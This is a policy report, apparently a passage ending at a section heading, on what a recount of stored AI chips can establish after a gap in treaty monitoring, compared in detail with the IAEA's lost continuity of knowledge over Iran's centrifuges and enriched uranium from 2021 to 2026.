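# What re-baselining an AI chip inventory cannot restore after monitoring lapses

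## What stored AI chips are monitored for, and what a recount establishes

Training an advanced AI model often takes thousands of specialised processors, called AI chips, linked together in one data centre. Governments could therefore limit AI development by controlling where these chips are and what runs on them. Several researchers have drafted international agreements to do this, though none is in force. Under these agreements, states would keep their AI chips at declared sites, and inspectors would monitor them with cameras, seals, sensors and visits.

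Monitoring under any such agreement would probably lapse somewhere eventually, because equipment fails and governments get into disputes. The United States and Russia stopped inspecting each other's nuclear forces under the New START treaty when the COVID-19 pandemic began, and Russia later suspended its participation, as Baker (2023) recounts in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Inspectors who return to a store of AI chips after an interruption can count the chips and read the serial numbers, and they may find every unit where it should be. They will have a much harder time learning whether anyone ran the chips in the meantime, took some apart to copy the design, or moved them elsewhere and brought them back, and they may never learn some of this.

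### Proposals to gather AI chips at declared sites

Much of the writing on this subject compares AI chips to nuclear material. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) sets the goal of treating advanced AI chips the way governments treat enriched uranium. It argues that governments can control chips directly because they are physical objects, unlike algorithms and data.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a full treaty text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above a set size, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer). Scher and colleagues write that the political will to adopt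 the treaty does not yet exist.

Article V of the draft would require each state to find every large group of AI chips on its territory and bring it into a declared, monitored facility within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force. Large data centres could stay where they are and become declared facilities. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place or connected by fast network links. A group is large if it has more than 16 H100-equivalents, meaning more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private owners.

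Each state would also give the coalition's technical body a register of these chips, listing their locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and would have to update it at least every 90 days. A state that wanted to move chips would give 14 days' notice and wait for approval, and inspectors could watch the move. The technical body could also demand chain-of-custody records, which document who held the chips at each step of a transfer. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body had certified their destruction.

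A register records where chips are but little about how they are used, so Article VII adds monitoring of their use. The methods it lists include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and repeat runs of the work that operators declare. If the technical body judges that these methods cannot give enough assurance, the chips must be switched off, and inspectors must keep verifying that they stay off. Stored chips, in this sense, are working chips that are switched off and monitored to show that they are still in the building and not running.

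Scher and colleagues also want chips gathered in few places to limit breakout. Breakout time is how long a state would need, after deciding to violate an agreement, to obtain what the agreement forbids, such as enough fissile material for a nuclear weapon or, here, a prohibited AI model. If the world scrapped its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a violator might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure, whereas it would only need to switch on chips stored in a warehouse. They accept the shorter breakout time so that people can keep using existing AI, and they rely on monitoring to give warning and on concentrated sites being easier to disable. That trade-off is defensible, but it makes a lapse in monitoring more serious.

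Baker worked out the book-keeping half of the idea earlier, in 2023, showing how inspectors could verify national accounts of AI chips with methods adapted from nuclear arms control. He presented the scheme as a demonstration of what could be done and said explicitly that it was not a policy suggestion. Every advanced AI chip would carry a unique identifier, and states would report where each one was. Inspectors would pick identifiers at random from the list, ask the operator to produce those chips, and check that each was there and had not been tampered with. They would also count the chips in server rooms, in case undeclared chips were hidden among the declared ones. A site might have to hold chips for a minimum period after they arrived, so that its operator could not always claim that a requested chip had left the day before.

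Random checks of this kind are efficient. To have probability p of selecting at least one missing chip when M out of N are missing, inspectors need to ask to see about ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N) chips. If one chip in a hundred is missing, about 230 checks give a 90 percent chance of detecting the loss, however large the store. Baker applied the formula to a hypothetical world with 2.5 billion relevant chips and a violation that needs 100,000 of them for a year, and got about 58,000 checks a year. According to MIRI's *Summary* of an earlier study of verification methods, inspectors could count chips, examine them for tampering and install cameras almost immediately with current technology.

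These checks find chips that are missing on the day of the inspection. A chip that was removed after one inspection and returned before the next would pass every check, so Baker adds video surveillance of the sites.

### Continuity of knowledge, baselines and gaps

Nuclear inspectors use the term "continuity of knowledge" for an unbroken record, from seals, cameras, sensors and inspections, that lets an inspector vouch for an item without examining it afresh. The idea comes from the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. An inspector measures the contents of a container once and seals it. On the next visit, the inspector examines the seal, the container and the way the two are joined, and does not need to measure the contents again if all three are intact. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022)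 describes passive seals, which carry a unique number and unique markings, and active seals, which contain a battery-powered circuit that logs each opening and closing. Scher and colleagues quote figures showing that the agency has more than 23,000 seals in place and over 1,400 surveillance cameras.

Confidence in such a record comes in degrees. *Attaining and Maintaining a Continuity of Knowledge to Draw Safeguards Conclusions*, an article by American nuclear specialists, treats it as depending on factors that include the time since the last measurement, the authentication of the data, and what inspectors know about how their systems have failed before. In a sealed hall, a camera outage of an hour does little harm, but one that lasts a season forces inspectors to start again.

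A baseline is the verified starting inventory against which inspectors check later declarations. A monitoring gap is a period in which the monitoring record was not kept or was lost. Re-baselining means setting a new baseline after the gap by counting, identifying and examining what is present. The recount is the step that confirms the number and identity of the chips. Inspectors look above all for diversion, the permanent or temporary movement of items from their declared place or purpose to an undeclared one. Residual uncertainty is what inspectors still do not know about the gap after every available check.

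Even the first baseline for AI chips would take some effort, because millions of chips were sold before anyone thought of registering them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes following random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. It says existing chips would be a challenge, though inspectors could perhaps verify the locations and owners of many of them retroactively. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests tracing a random sample of exported chips through contracts, bills of lading, transport logs and the receiving site's intake records, and says that tracing every chip would not be feasible. Custody papers can strengthen a baseline considerably, but they are less useful for a gap in monitoring because they cover only the movements that someone chose to record.

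From here on, this report assumes a perfect recount, in which inspectors find every chip on the register, every serial number is genuine, and no dummy stands in for a real unit. Actual recounts would fall short of this. A state may also have other chips it never declared, a problem that Scher and colleagues call a significant challenge. Setting both problems aside leaves only uncertainty about what happened before the recount.

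### From the present state to past events

In a hypothetical case, a warehouse holds several thousand AI chips, all switched off. The cameras fail, and the host government keeps inspectors out for six weeks. When the inspectors return, they recount the chips without error, and the numbers match the earlier records.

Several histories could have produced that result. The chips may have stood untouched for all six weeks. The owner may have connected them where they were, run them for a month and disconnected them again. Someone may have trucked them to an undeclared data centre and returned them in the last week. Or engineers may have opened a few units, recorded the circuit layout and reassembled them. A recount gives the same result in all four cases, and counting more carefully would not help, since the count was already perfect. A full count is equally likely whether the chips ran or stood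 idle, so it does not change the relative odds of those two histories.

The recount does rule out the possibility that chips were removed and are still missing. This matters because a state that had kept two thousand chips could go on using them for years. The recount also gives inspectors a sound baseline for future monitoring. But it cannot distinguish chips that never left from chips that were removed and returned before the count.

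To choose among the remaining possible histories, inspectors need a trace, meaning an effect that one history would produce and the others would not. The trace must last until the inspectors arrive and be somewhere they can reach. Nobody with an interest in the answer can have had the chance to erase or forge it. These conditions are hard to meet for events inside a building that the suspect controlled throughout.

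Several thousand chips running for a month use a great deal of power and give off a great deal of heat. The heat soon dissipates. Meter readings may still show the power consumption, but the meter belongs to the operator or to a utility under the same government, so if that government is the suspect, its records cannot settle whether the chips ran. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes sensors next to the chips to log their power draw, and MIRI mentions requiring data centres to log chip activity for later audit. Such logs would be excellent evidence for as long as inspectors could trust the equipment and the data. But if the equipment stopped working along with the rest of the monitoring, no log covers the lapse, and if only the owner was looking after the equipment, the owner could have edited the log.

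Inspectors can draw a conclusion from finding no trace of an event only if they are sure that the event would have left one and that nobody could have removed it. An empty activity log could mean that the chip never ran or that someone wiped the log. Even a state that left its chips alone for the six weeks may be unable to prove it, because it could have made up any evidence it offers.

Witnesses may be able to say what happened to the chips even if the logs have been wiped. Moving or running thousands of chips takes drivers, guards and technicians, and some of them may talk. The draft by Scher and colleagues protects whistleblowers for this reason, and Baker counts human sources as an extra layer beyond his technical checks. A credible witness could establish that the chips ran. Witnesses probably could not establish that the chips did not run unless someone trustworthy had been in the warehouse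 for the whole six weeks, which would amount to monitoring.

### Uranium and chips compared

When inspectors find a broken seal on a container of uranium, they can open the container and measure its contents. The IAEA glossary notes that such an anomaly does not necessarily mean that material has been removed, and that the ultimate way to resolve it is to verify the nuclear material itself. This works because the danger lies in the material. Uranium that has gone into a bomb is no longer in the container, so measuring what is there now shows whether any is missing.

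Use also changes uranium. Enrichment alters the proportions of its isotopes, the variants of the element that differ in mass, and time in a reactor turns part of it into plutonium and radioactive fission products. The gamma radiation from used fuel depends on the fuel's history, so inspectors can measure it to check the operator's account. They also wipe surfaces in buildings with clean cloth, which laboratories can test for minute traces of past work with nuclear material. *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019) states that detectors placed near a reactor can recover continuity of knowledge after it has been lost. Neutrinos are particles that stream out of a working reactor through any shielding, and they carry information about what is burning in the core.

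Nuclear inspection can still fail. *Nu Tools* (2021), a study based on interviews with specialists, found general satisfaction with the existing methods for safeguarding reactors, but it also reports documented cases in which states misused research reactors without IAEA safeguards detecting it. Even so, a nuclear inspector who arrives late can get some evidence from physical measurements.

Using chips leaves much less physical evidence. A chip is nearly unchanged after running for a month. It has taken in electricity, given off heat and produced numbers. If it was used for training, those numbers are model weights, which make up a trained AI model. Somebody can copy the weights to a drive, carry them out of the building and keep them anywhere. Research results are even easier to take away, since the researchers can remember them. The weights and results can therefore leave while every chip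 stays in the store, and a recount would find nothing missing. Baker lists this lack of evidence among the major differences between the nuclear and AI fields. Centrifuges making weapons-grade uranium scatter distinctive particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, and AI has no obvious analogue.

A centrifuge, the spinning machine that enriches uranium, may be a better comparison for an AI chip than stored uranium. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes this comparison, and likens a data centre to an enrichment plant. Like a chip, a centrifuge looks much the same after a month's work as it did before, and the IAEA's loss of knowledge about Iran's centrifuges after 2021 shows how serious a monitoring gap can be when the monitored items are machines. But a centrifuge needs uranium, which is accounted for separately, so secret enrichment should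 leave a discrepancy in the uranium accounts unless the state has an undeclared supply. Nobody keeps comparable accounts of training data. The paper itself warns that the technical methods for monitoring uranium would not carry over to computing, and that nuclear proliferation offers no obvious parallel to the release of model weights.

Chips may, however, carry some evidence of past use, because electronics age with use and some devices keep internal counters of their activity. How much of this evidence an inspector could read after a capable owner had tried to remove it is an empirical question, and the answer could vary by hardware.

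How the chips were used during the lapse affects breakout time. If 1,000 H100-equivalents went unmonitored for 20 days, they could have done up to 20,000 chip-days of work, where a chip-day is one H100-equivalent running for one day. A recount would give the same result whether they did all of that work or none. Whether that much work would matter depends on the agreement's training limits. In principle, though, a state could have its chips back under seal and still have a partly trained prohibited model, which would shorten its next breakout.

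A temporary absence makes the same worry worse, since the chips may have run at a site with no sensors. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy enough to locate, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Copied designs create a different risk. Although the same draft would monitor chip factories and restrict research into better chips, a state with stolen designs and its own factory might begin to make chips that never enter any register.

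| Question about the chips after a gap | Does a perfect recount answer it? |
|---|---|
| Is the right number present? | Yes |
| Are they the same chips as before? | Yes |
| Did anyone run them during the gap? | No |
| Did anyone copy their designs? | No |
| Did any of them leave and come back? | No |

Evidence that the chips had been used would have to come from the electronics or the power supply, and evidence that they had been away from storage would have to come from gate records, satellite pictures or the drivers who moved them. Copying of their designs might be discovered only years later, when a suspiciously similar chip from an unmonitored factory turned up.

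## Iran's centrifuges, 2021–2026: a new baseline with a permanent gap

The IAEA has faced a similar monitoring gap in Iran since 2021, involving centrifuges rather than chips. Its inspectors lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making, first because Iran withheld the camera recordings and later because it had the cameras removed. At each stage the agency reported what it thought it could still recover, so the case shows fairly precisely how a gap that inspectors could have closed became permanent.

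Centrifuges enrich uranium by concentrating uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, fuel for most nuclear power stations up to about 5 percent, and weapons material about 90 percent. Iran runs its centrifuges in linked groups called cascades, often of 174 machines. The hardest parts to make include the rotor tube, the cylinder that spins, and the bellows, a flexible joint in the rotor tubes of some models. Inspectors who count these parts in the workshops that make them know roughly how many centrifuges a country can have.

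Iran accepted monitoring of its workshops under the 2015 nuclear deal with the United States and five other powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). The deal limited Iran to 5,060 working centrifuges of its oldest model, the IR-1, and to 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to at most 3.67 percent. *Reconstructing Iran's Nuclear Baseline* (Schiff, 2026) says these limits kept Iran's breakout time at a year or more. Inspectors could monitor component production continuously and enter the enrichment plants every day. The United States withdrew in May 2018, Iran began to exceed the limits a year later, and on 23 February 2021 it stopped implementing the deal altogether.

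An older safeguards agreement, which covers nuclear material at declared sites, still bound Iran after that date. Until June 2025, inspectors kept visiting the enrichment plants, where they measured uranium and counted the installed centrifuges. But they could no longer monitor the manufacture and storage of centrifuges, or the stocks of heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. The gap in the uranium record therefore began four years after the gap in the centrifuge record, and the IAEA judged the two differently.

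### From sealed recordings to no recordings

In February 2021 Iran and the IAEA agreed on a stopgap under which the cameras and sensors would keep running, but the data would stay in Iran under seal, where the IAEA could not see it. Agency technicians could service the equipment every three months. If Iran had returned to the deal, inspectors would have reviewed the recordings from the months they had missed. The IAEA had lost access to the data at this point, but the equipment was still collecting it. An agreement on AI chips could likewise keep sensors logging under seal during a political dispute, giving diplomats time to settle it before any data was lost for good.

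The arrangement suffered its first serious damage within four months, when an incident at a centrifuge component workshop in Karaj in June 2021 wrecked some of the IAEA's equipment and destroyed data. Iran did not let the agency install replacement cameras until December. In *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (9 June 2022), the IAEA reported that it could not be certain the workshop had produced nothing in the meantime. It concluded that it could no longer recover full continuity of knowledge of Iran's production of rotor tubes and bellows since February 2021.

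The IAEA still expected to be able to make a weaker check. If Iran eventually declared what it had made, inspectors could check whether the declaration was consistent with all the information they had, including the surviving recordings. This is useful because a state that invents its figures has to make them fit evidence it cannot alter. But a declaration can agree with every surviving recording and still leave out whatever the workshop made while no camera was running.

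On 8 June 2022 Iran told the agency that it would have the JCPOA equipment taken out. Over the next three days inspectors removed 27 cameras, a device at the Natanz plant that measured enrichment as it happened, and a flow meter at a heavy water plant. They stored the equipment and its data at the same sites, again under seal. For at least the next five months, no agency instrument recorded activity in the workshops.

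The IAEA said it might still be able to judge whether Iran's declarations were consistent if the old data stayed under seal and the monitoring equipment was reinstalled within three to four weeks. A longer interruption would require far more stringent inspections. The agency did not explain how it arrived at this rough limit.

One possible reason is the production rate. Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, later estimated that Iran made at least 13,345 advanced centrifuges between February 2021 and May 2025, an average of about 60 a week. At that rate, the workshops could have made about 240 machines in four weeks, or little more than one cascade, and about 1,300 in five months. Iran could therefore have hidden relatively few machines from a short interruption, even if it had hidden every one it made. Actual output surely varied from month to month, so these figures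 are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

A three-to-four-week rule would work poorly for AI chips, because a workshop adds centrifuges to a stock slowly, whereas a store of working chips could run at full capacity soon after the cameras failed.

### What a new baseline would require

The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (10 November 2022) covers what inspectors could establish if Iran returned fully to the deal (paragraphs 8 to 11). Inspectors had been unable to verify centrifuge production for almost two years, including the roughly five months since the monitoring equipment was removed. According to the agency, a new baseline would take considerable time and leave some uncertainty, which would grow the longer the situation lasted.

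Inspectors would begin with the sealed recordings from February 2021 to June 2022. They would have to compare these with Iran's declarations for the same months to confirm that the recordings were complete, accurate and unaltered. Iran would also have to hand over all its related records. Inspectors would then check those records for consistency using additional measures, including the wider access available under the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that lets them visit places a state has not declared as nuclear sites.

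Most of this procedure cannot be applied to the months without cameras. Inspectors could compare Iran's declaration with its records, but both would come from the party under suspicion. The IAEA wrote that even if every other step went well, it would face considerable challenges in confirming the declared inventory for that period. It could eventually establish a new baseline, but it could not rule out that Iran's activities after June 2022 had been at a significantly different level from those it had seen before.

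| Period | Evidence about the workshops | What full Iranian cooperation would allow |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 to June 2022 | Sealed recordings, with a hole at Karaj | A check of Iran's declarations against independent data |
| The months without cameras, from June 2022 | Iran's own records | A check of Iran's declarations against Iran's records |
| After monitoring resumes | New cameras and inspections | Direct verification |

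Inspectors still had regular access to the enrichment halls and could count the centrifuges installed there. On 1 November 2022, for example, they verified which cascades at Natanz were running, which stood idle and which Iran had yet to finish. But a count of installed machines gives only a minimum for production, because others may be in storage as spares or may have broken and been scrapped. The IAEA had once used cameras to watch Iran take IR-1 machines out of storage to replace failed ones, and it lost that information too. The difference between the count and the true total might consist of breakages, spares, a secret stockpile or some of each.

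Stored AI chips are easier to account for than Iran's centrifuges because a warehouse makes no new chips. Inspectors who begin with a complete register know how many to expect, and a perfect recount shows whether any are missing. The nearest equivalent to Iran's workshops would be a chip factory that went unmonitored for a while. Inspectors could then count every registered chip correctly and still not know how many others the factory had made.

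By 2025 the agency was calling the centrifuge gap permanent, having earlier described it as a challenge. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (3 September 2025) states that the removal of its equipment caused the agency to lose continuity of knowledge about the production and current inventory of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, heavy water and ore concentrate, "which it will not be possible to restore". This is consistent with the 2022 finding, because the agency can still set a baseline from which to monitor future production, though it has given up on connecting that baseline to the old record.

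The wording changed after almost three more years in which the agency could not monitor production. It had put cameras back in the Isfahan workshops in May 2023 but had no access to their data. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The strikes destroyed two buildings at Karaj and hit a workshop at Isfahan and a building at the Tehran Research Center. The agency had stored recordings at the Tehran centre and at workshops in Isfahan, so the strikes may also have destroyed some of the evidence from before June 2022. Storing sealed data in the building it describes suits a host that distrusts inspectors, but a single fire or bomb can then destroy both the equipment and its records.

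Schiff, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, argues that Iran itself may no longer be able to give inspectors a full account of its centrifuges, even if it wanted to. Rebuilding the baseline would take an Iranian declaration, damage assessments, and the counting and tagging of every rotor, every bellows and every machine that makes them. She thinks the result would probably still be incomplete, because the strikes are likely to have damaged records, several leading scientists are dead, and Iran probably confined knowledge of the programme to small groups to prevent leaks.

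That is a problem for plans to settle gaps through cooperation. Inspectors usually treat an incomplete account as a sign of concealment, and an honest state with poor records would look much the same as a dishonest one. For chips, this is a reason to require operators to keep duplicate logs off-site from the start, since nobody can assemble them later.

### Enriched uranium after June 2025

Until the strikes of June 2025, the IAEA kept a good record of Iran's uranium, though a somewhat less precise one than before 2021. It could verify enriched material only after Iran had removed it from the cascades, and had to estimate what was still inside. The agency stopped its inspections when the strikes began on 13 June, and by the end of the month it had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran has not let inspectors into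 any of the bombed sites since the strikes.

The agency had unusually recent data at the start of this second gap. Inspectors had been at the Fordow enrichment plant on 10 June and at the pilot plant at Natanz on 11 June. The agency used their measurements, Iranian declarations and the plants' past performance to estimate that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium on 13 June. Of this, 440.9 kilograms was enriched to up to 60 percent, a short step from weapons grade. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) adds that inspectors had verified 432.9 of those kilograms directly. The other 8 kilograms, less than 2 percent, were an estimate.

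In September 2025 the agency wrote that its loss of continuity over uranium "urgently needs to be addressed", but that it would not be able to restore continuity over centrifuges. The distinction makes sense, because inspectors know how much uranium there should be and can measure how much there is. If they eventually find 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent in its containers, they will have good reason to think that Iran did not turn any of it into a bomb.

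Iran Watch calculates that to make five weapons, Iran would need to feed 167 kilograms of its 60 percent enriched uranium into centrifuges, which would produce 100 kilograms of weapons-grade material and leave the rest as waste. If it did, an inspector who later weighed the declared stock would find about 274 kilograms instead of 441. Iran could in principle make up the missing weight by mixing the product and waste back together, but then it would no longer have the weapons-grade material.

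Like the uranium stock, a store of AI chips has a known total, but finding every chip proves much less than finding all the uranium. A state can train a model while monitoring has lapsed, then return every chip and keep the model weights.

Re-measuring uranium also has limits, and the bombing has made them worse. If inspectors get into the tunnels and find 400 kilograms, 40 fewer than expected, the rest might be under rubble, have leaked from broken containers or pipework, or be in a hidden workshop. Schiff warns that if Iran says some material is destroyed or buried beyond reach, inspectors may be unable to check. Before the war, a shortfall of that size would have been strong evidence of diversion, but now it has innocent explanations that a state could use to hide diversion.

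Even a full recovery would not reveal where the uranium had been. Schiff describes satellite pictures from June 2025 of convoys carrying blue barrels away from Isfahan, which some analysts thought held enriched uranium. The pictures cannot show what was in the barrels. If the containers are back in place when inspectors arrive, inspectors will be able to confirm by measurement that the material is intact, but not where it went. This hardly matters for uranium, because a state gains little by moving it without changing it. Inspectors would also learn nothing about uranium that Iran had never declared, and the agency has had concerns about undeclared material in Iran since well before the war.

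ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) reports that, under IAEA guidelines, inspectors should normally verify highly enriched uranium every month. The interval is short because a state could quickly convert this material for weapons. A measurement after a year may show that all the uranium is still there, but it cannot provide the early warning that the eleven missed inspections would have given.

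### The position after the strikes of February 2026

In September 2025 the IAEA and Iran signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, but Iran declared it terminated on 20 November. In a letter of 29 January 2026 the agency warned that without declarations, reports and access it could not conclude that Iran had not diverted declared material. Iran replied that military threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable".

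Meanwhile, the agency relied on commercial satellite images. They showed regular traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. They also showed activity at Natanz and Fordow. PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify* quotes the agency as saying it could not confirm the nature or purpose of that activity without access. Trucks at a tunnel could be clearing debris, reinforcing the entrance or removing the uranium.

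The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. The IAEA's next assessment, sent to governments on 4 June, contained no major changes despite three months of war, according to Reuters' *First IAEA report on Iran's nuclear programme since February shows little change* (2026). The agency could not provide the current size, composition or location of the enriched uranium stockpile, or the number of centrifuges. For the stockpile, it repeated its year-old figures from June 2025. *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026), from the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, describes a near-total loss of monitoring. It lists Fordow, an older tunnel at Natanz and a deep site called Pickaxe Mountain as other places where the uranium might be.

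The agency still did not call the uranium gap irreparable. It wrote in June that its loss of continuity over the declared material at the affected sites needed to be addressed "with the utmost urgency".

A statement at the United Nations a month later can be read as going further. On 10 July, Rosemary DiCarlo, the UN's under-secretary-general for political affairs, told the Security Council that the IAEA had lost continuity of knowledge across all of Iran's declared nuclear facilities (DiCarlo, 2026, *USG DiCarlo urges constructive engagement towards peaceful resolution of Iran nuclear issue*). She said the loss extended to the production and inventory of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, heavy water and ore concentrate. She then added, "The Agency assessed that this knowledge could not be restored."

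DiCarlo was almost certainly repeating the IAEA's September 2025 finding that its knowledge of Iran's centrifuges and related items could not be recovered. In the original text, "this knowledge" directly follows a list of those same items, though out of context it could mean everything the agency had ever known about Iran's nuclear sites. The narrower reading also fits the agency's June report, in which it asks for access to the uranium so that it can repair the loss.

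The United Nations' *Non-proliferation*, a machine transcript of the Security Council meeting, records the French representative saying that continuity of knowledge about the uranium had been lost and calling for access to verify it. Russia and China argued that the Council no longer had a mandate to discuss the matter because the resolution behind the 2015 deal had expired in October 2025. They lost a procedural vote by eleven to two, with two abstentions. An AI agreement could run into the same trouble if its members disagreed about whether it was still in force, since inspectors cannot use an agreement to regain access to a site if the host believes it has lapsed.

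A memorandum between the United States and Iran, dated 17 June, raised hopes of a settlement. It provided for diluting the enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision, but the agency did not get access. In September it referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Kossaify, 2026, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*).

The IAEA's latest report, sent to governments on 13 November 2026, gives particular attention to a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors have never seen. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. The agency does not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors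 therefore have no earlier baseline to restore for this plant. The agency also repeated its position that its lack of information about the uranium stockpile and lack of access to it "needs to be rectified with the utmost urgency".

Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks, but reaffirmed that it would resume its obligations when conditions allowed, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Its concern is real, because a list of where its uranium and centrifuges are would also be a list of targets. The agency suggested "technical and gradual measures" to resume monitoring. Inspectors had still not entered the bombed sites when the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling at a meeting of the agency's board on 19 November,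 according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

### Iran Watch's estimate and its assumed surplus

Governments wanted to know how quickly Iran could make a bomb, whether or not inspectors could tell them how many centrifuges it had. Iran Watch published an answer after the June 2025 strikes, using a method simple enough to follow in full.

Iran Watch's estimate starts with the advanced models, the IR-2m, IR-4 and IR-6, because the old IR-1 enriches uranium too slowly to be worth hiding. In February 2021 Iran had installed, or was installing, 690 IR-2m, 300 IR-4 and 302 IR-6 centrifuges. By May 2025 it had about 7,060, 4,321 and 3,256. The increase totals 13,345 machines, which Iran Watch treats as the minimum Iran could have made in that time. The total excludes machines that broke, and it could be slightly too high if Iran installed some machines that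 it already had in storage in 2021.

Iran Watch then assumes that Iran made 10 percent more of each model than it installed and hid the extras. That would come to 637, 402 and 295 centrifuges, or 1,334 in total.

The installed numbers come from inspections, but Iran Watch presents the 10 percent as a supposition, with no inspection, document or defector behind it. Nothing in the published record makes 10 percent more likely than zero or 25. Schiff recounts that when the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, was asked in 2023 whether Iran might have diverted centrifuges, he replied, "We don't know."

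Iran Watch converts centrifuge counts into enrichment time using the separative work unit (SWU), the standard measure of the effort needed to enrich uranium. It assumes that an IR-2m or IR-4 centrifuge does 4 SWU a year and an IR-6 does 6.6. Making fuel for five weapons from uranium enriched to 60 percent takes 560.5 SWU. A plant with 1,044 centrifuges in Iran's usual mix of models does about 12.68 SWU a day, so it would need a little over 44 days, which Iran Watch rounds up to 45. A larger plant would need proportionally less time.

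| Secret plant | SWU per day | Days to fuel five weapons from 60 percent uranium | Would 1,334 hidden machines fill it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,044 centrifuges | 12.68 | 45 | Yes, with 290 to spare |
| 1,566 centrifuges | 19.64 | 29 | No, 232 short |
| Two plants of 1,044 | 25.36 | 23 | No, 754 short |
| 3,132 centrifuges | 39.28 | 15 | No, 1,798 short |

The 10 percent surplus alone would supply enough centrifuges for only the slowest of these cases. For the others, Iran would also need to salvage machines from the bombed plants. Iran Watch counts 3,930 advanced centrifuges that were installed but not running at the time of the strikes, and thinks some may have survived because idle machines are less vulnerable to shock and power failure. About three quarters of them would fill a plant roughly the size of Fordow. The 15-day figure therefore depends on guesses about both bomb damage and secret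 production.

The range from 15 to 45 days also reflects only the size of the plant. The estimate depends just as much on the assumed surplus, since halving the surplus doubles the time. If all the hidden machines ran and Iran salvaged none, a surplus of 5 percent would mean about 667 machines and 67 days. With no surplus there would be no hidden plant, while a surplus of 10 percent would mean about 34 days and one of 20 percent about 17.

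Iran Watch's time estimate for five weapons would be the same whether Iran could reach all of its 60 percent uranium or only half, because five weapons need 167 kilograms and half of the May 2025 stock would be 204. If Iran could reach none of it, the estimate would rise to between 153 and 473 days starting from 5 percent uranium, or between 496 and 1,535 days starting from natural uranium. Whether Iran can reach the material in the tunnels can therefore change the estimate from weeks to months or years, and it is also the question that inspectors could most readily answer if Iran let them in.

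All these times are minimums because they leave out building the plant, installing the centrifuges and preparing them to run, and turning the enriched uranium into a weapon. Schiff thinks a plant Iran improvised after the strikes would take longer than the calculation implies, because it would also need power, cooling and equipment for handling the gas. She thinks the harder question is whether a finished plant already exists. If it does, most of the omitted time would already have passed.

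### The Institute's decision to give no figure

In September 2025, the Institute for Science and International Security stopped publishing breakout estimates for Iran, which it had done for more than 15 years. Its *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025) explains that an estimate would require "unsubstantiated speculation" about which centrifuges had survived and still worked, including any that Iran had made but not yet installed. It would also require speculation about how much enriched uranium Iran could access.

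The two groups disagree about the damage as well as the method. The Institute assessed that the strikes had destroyed or disabled all of the almost 22,000 centrifuges at Iran's three enrichment sites. If so, Iran has nothing to salvage, and the 15-day plant would need a hidden surplus of about 23 percent. The Institute concluded that Iran had no identifiable route to producing weapons-grade uranium in its centrifuge plants.

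The Institute had a good reason to leave the estimate blank. Earlier breakout estimates started from machines that inspectors had counted and uranium they had weighed, and the calculation added little uncertainty. After June 2025, the same calculation would have produced a figure that looked just as precise but had no comparable data behind it, and longtime readers of the series might well have missed the difference. Omitting the figure showed them that information had been lost.

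But officials who have to decide how often to fly a surveillance aircraft, or how long to let negotiations run, need some idea of the time available. The Institute's report gives no estimate of whether a secret plant would need weeks or years, so officials have to make their own, and they may do so badly. Some will assume the worst, and others will read "no identifiable route" as "no route", though the machines that matter most are the ones nobody has identified.

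Iran Watch's scenario shows that about 1,000 hidden centrifuges would be enough for a small plant, which is under 8 percent of the number Iran is thought to have made since 2021. Inspectors can use that figure to decide how accurate a future inventory has to be. They could tolerate an uncertainty of 1 percent in production, but not 10 percent.

People may lose sight of the condition as the estimate spreads. Schiff keeps the "if" but describes the 1,300 machines as "unaccounted", a word that in Iraq's case helped persuade people that gaps in the records were actual weapons. Someone who sees the number in a speech or a headline may take it for a count of real centrifuges. Iran Watch could have reduced this risk by giving results for several surpluses, including zero, so that no single percentage looked like a finding. With that change, its approach would serve decision-makers better than publishing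 no estimate. The Institute's objection would still apply to anyone who picked one of those results and called it Iran's breakout time.

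## North Korea's reactor fuel, 1994: objects counted, history lost

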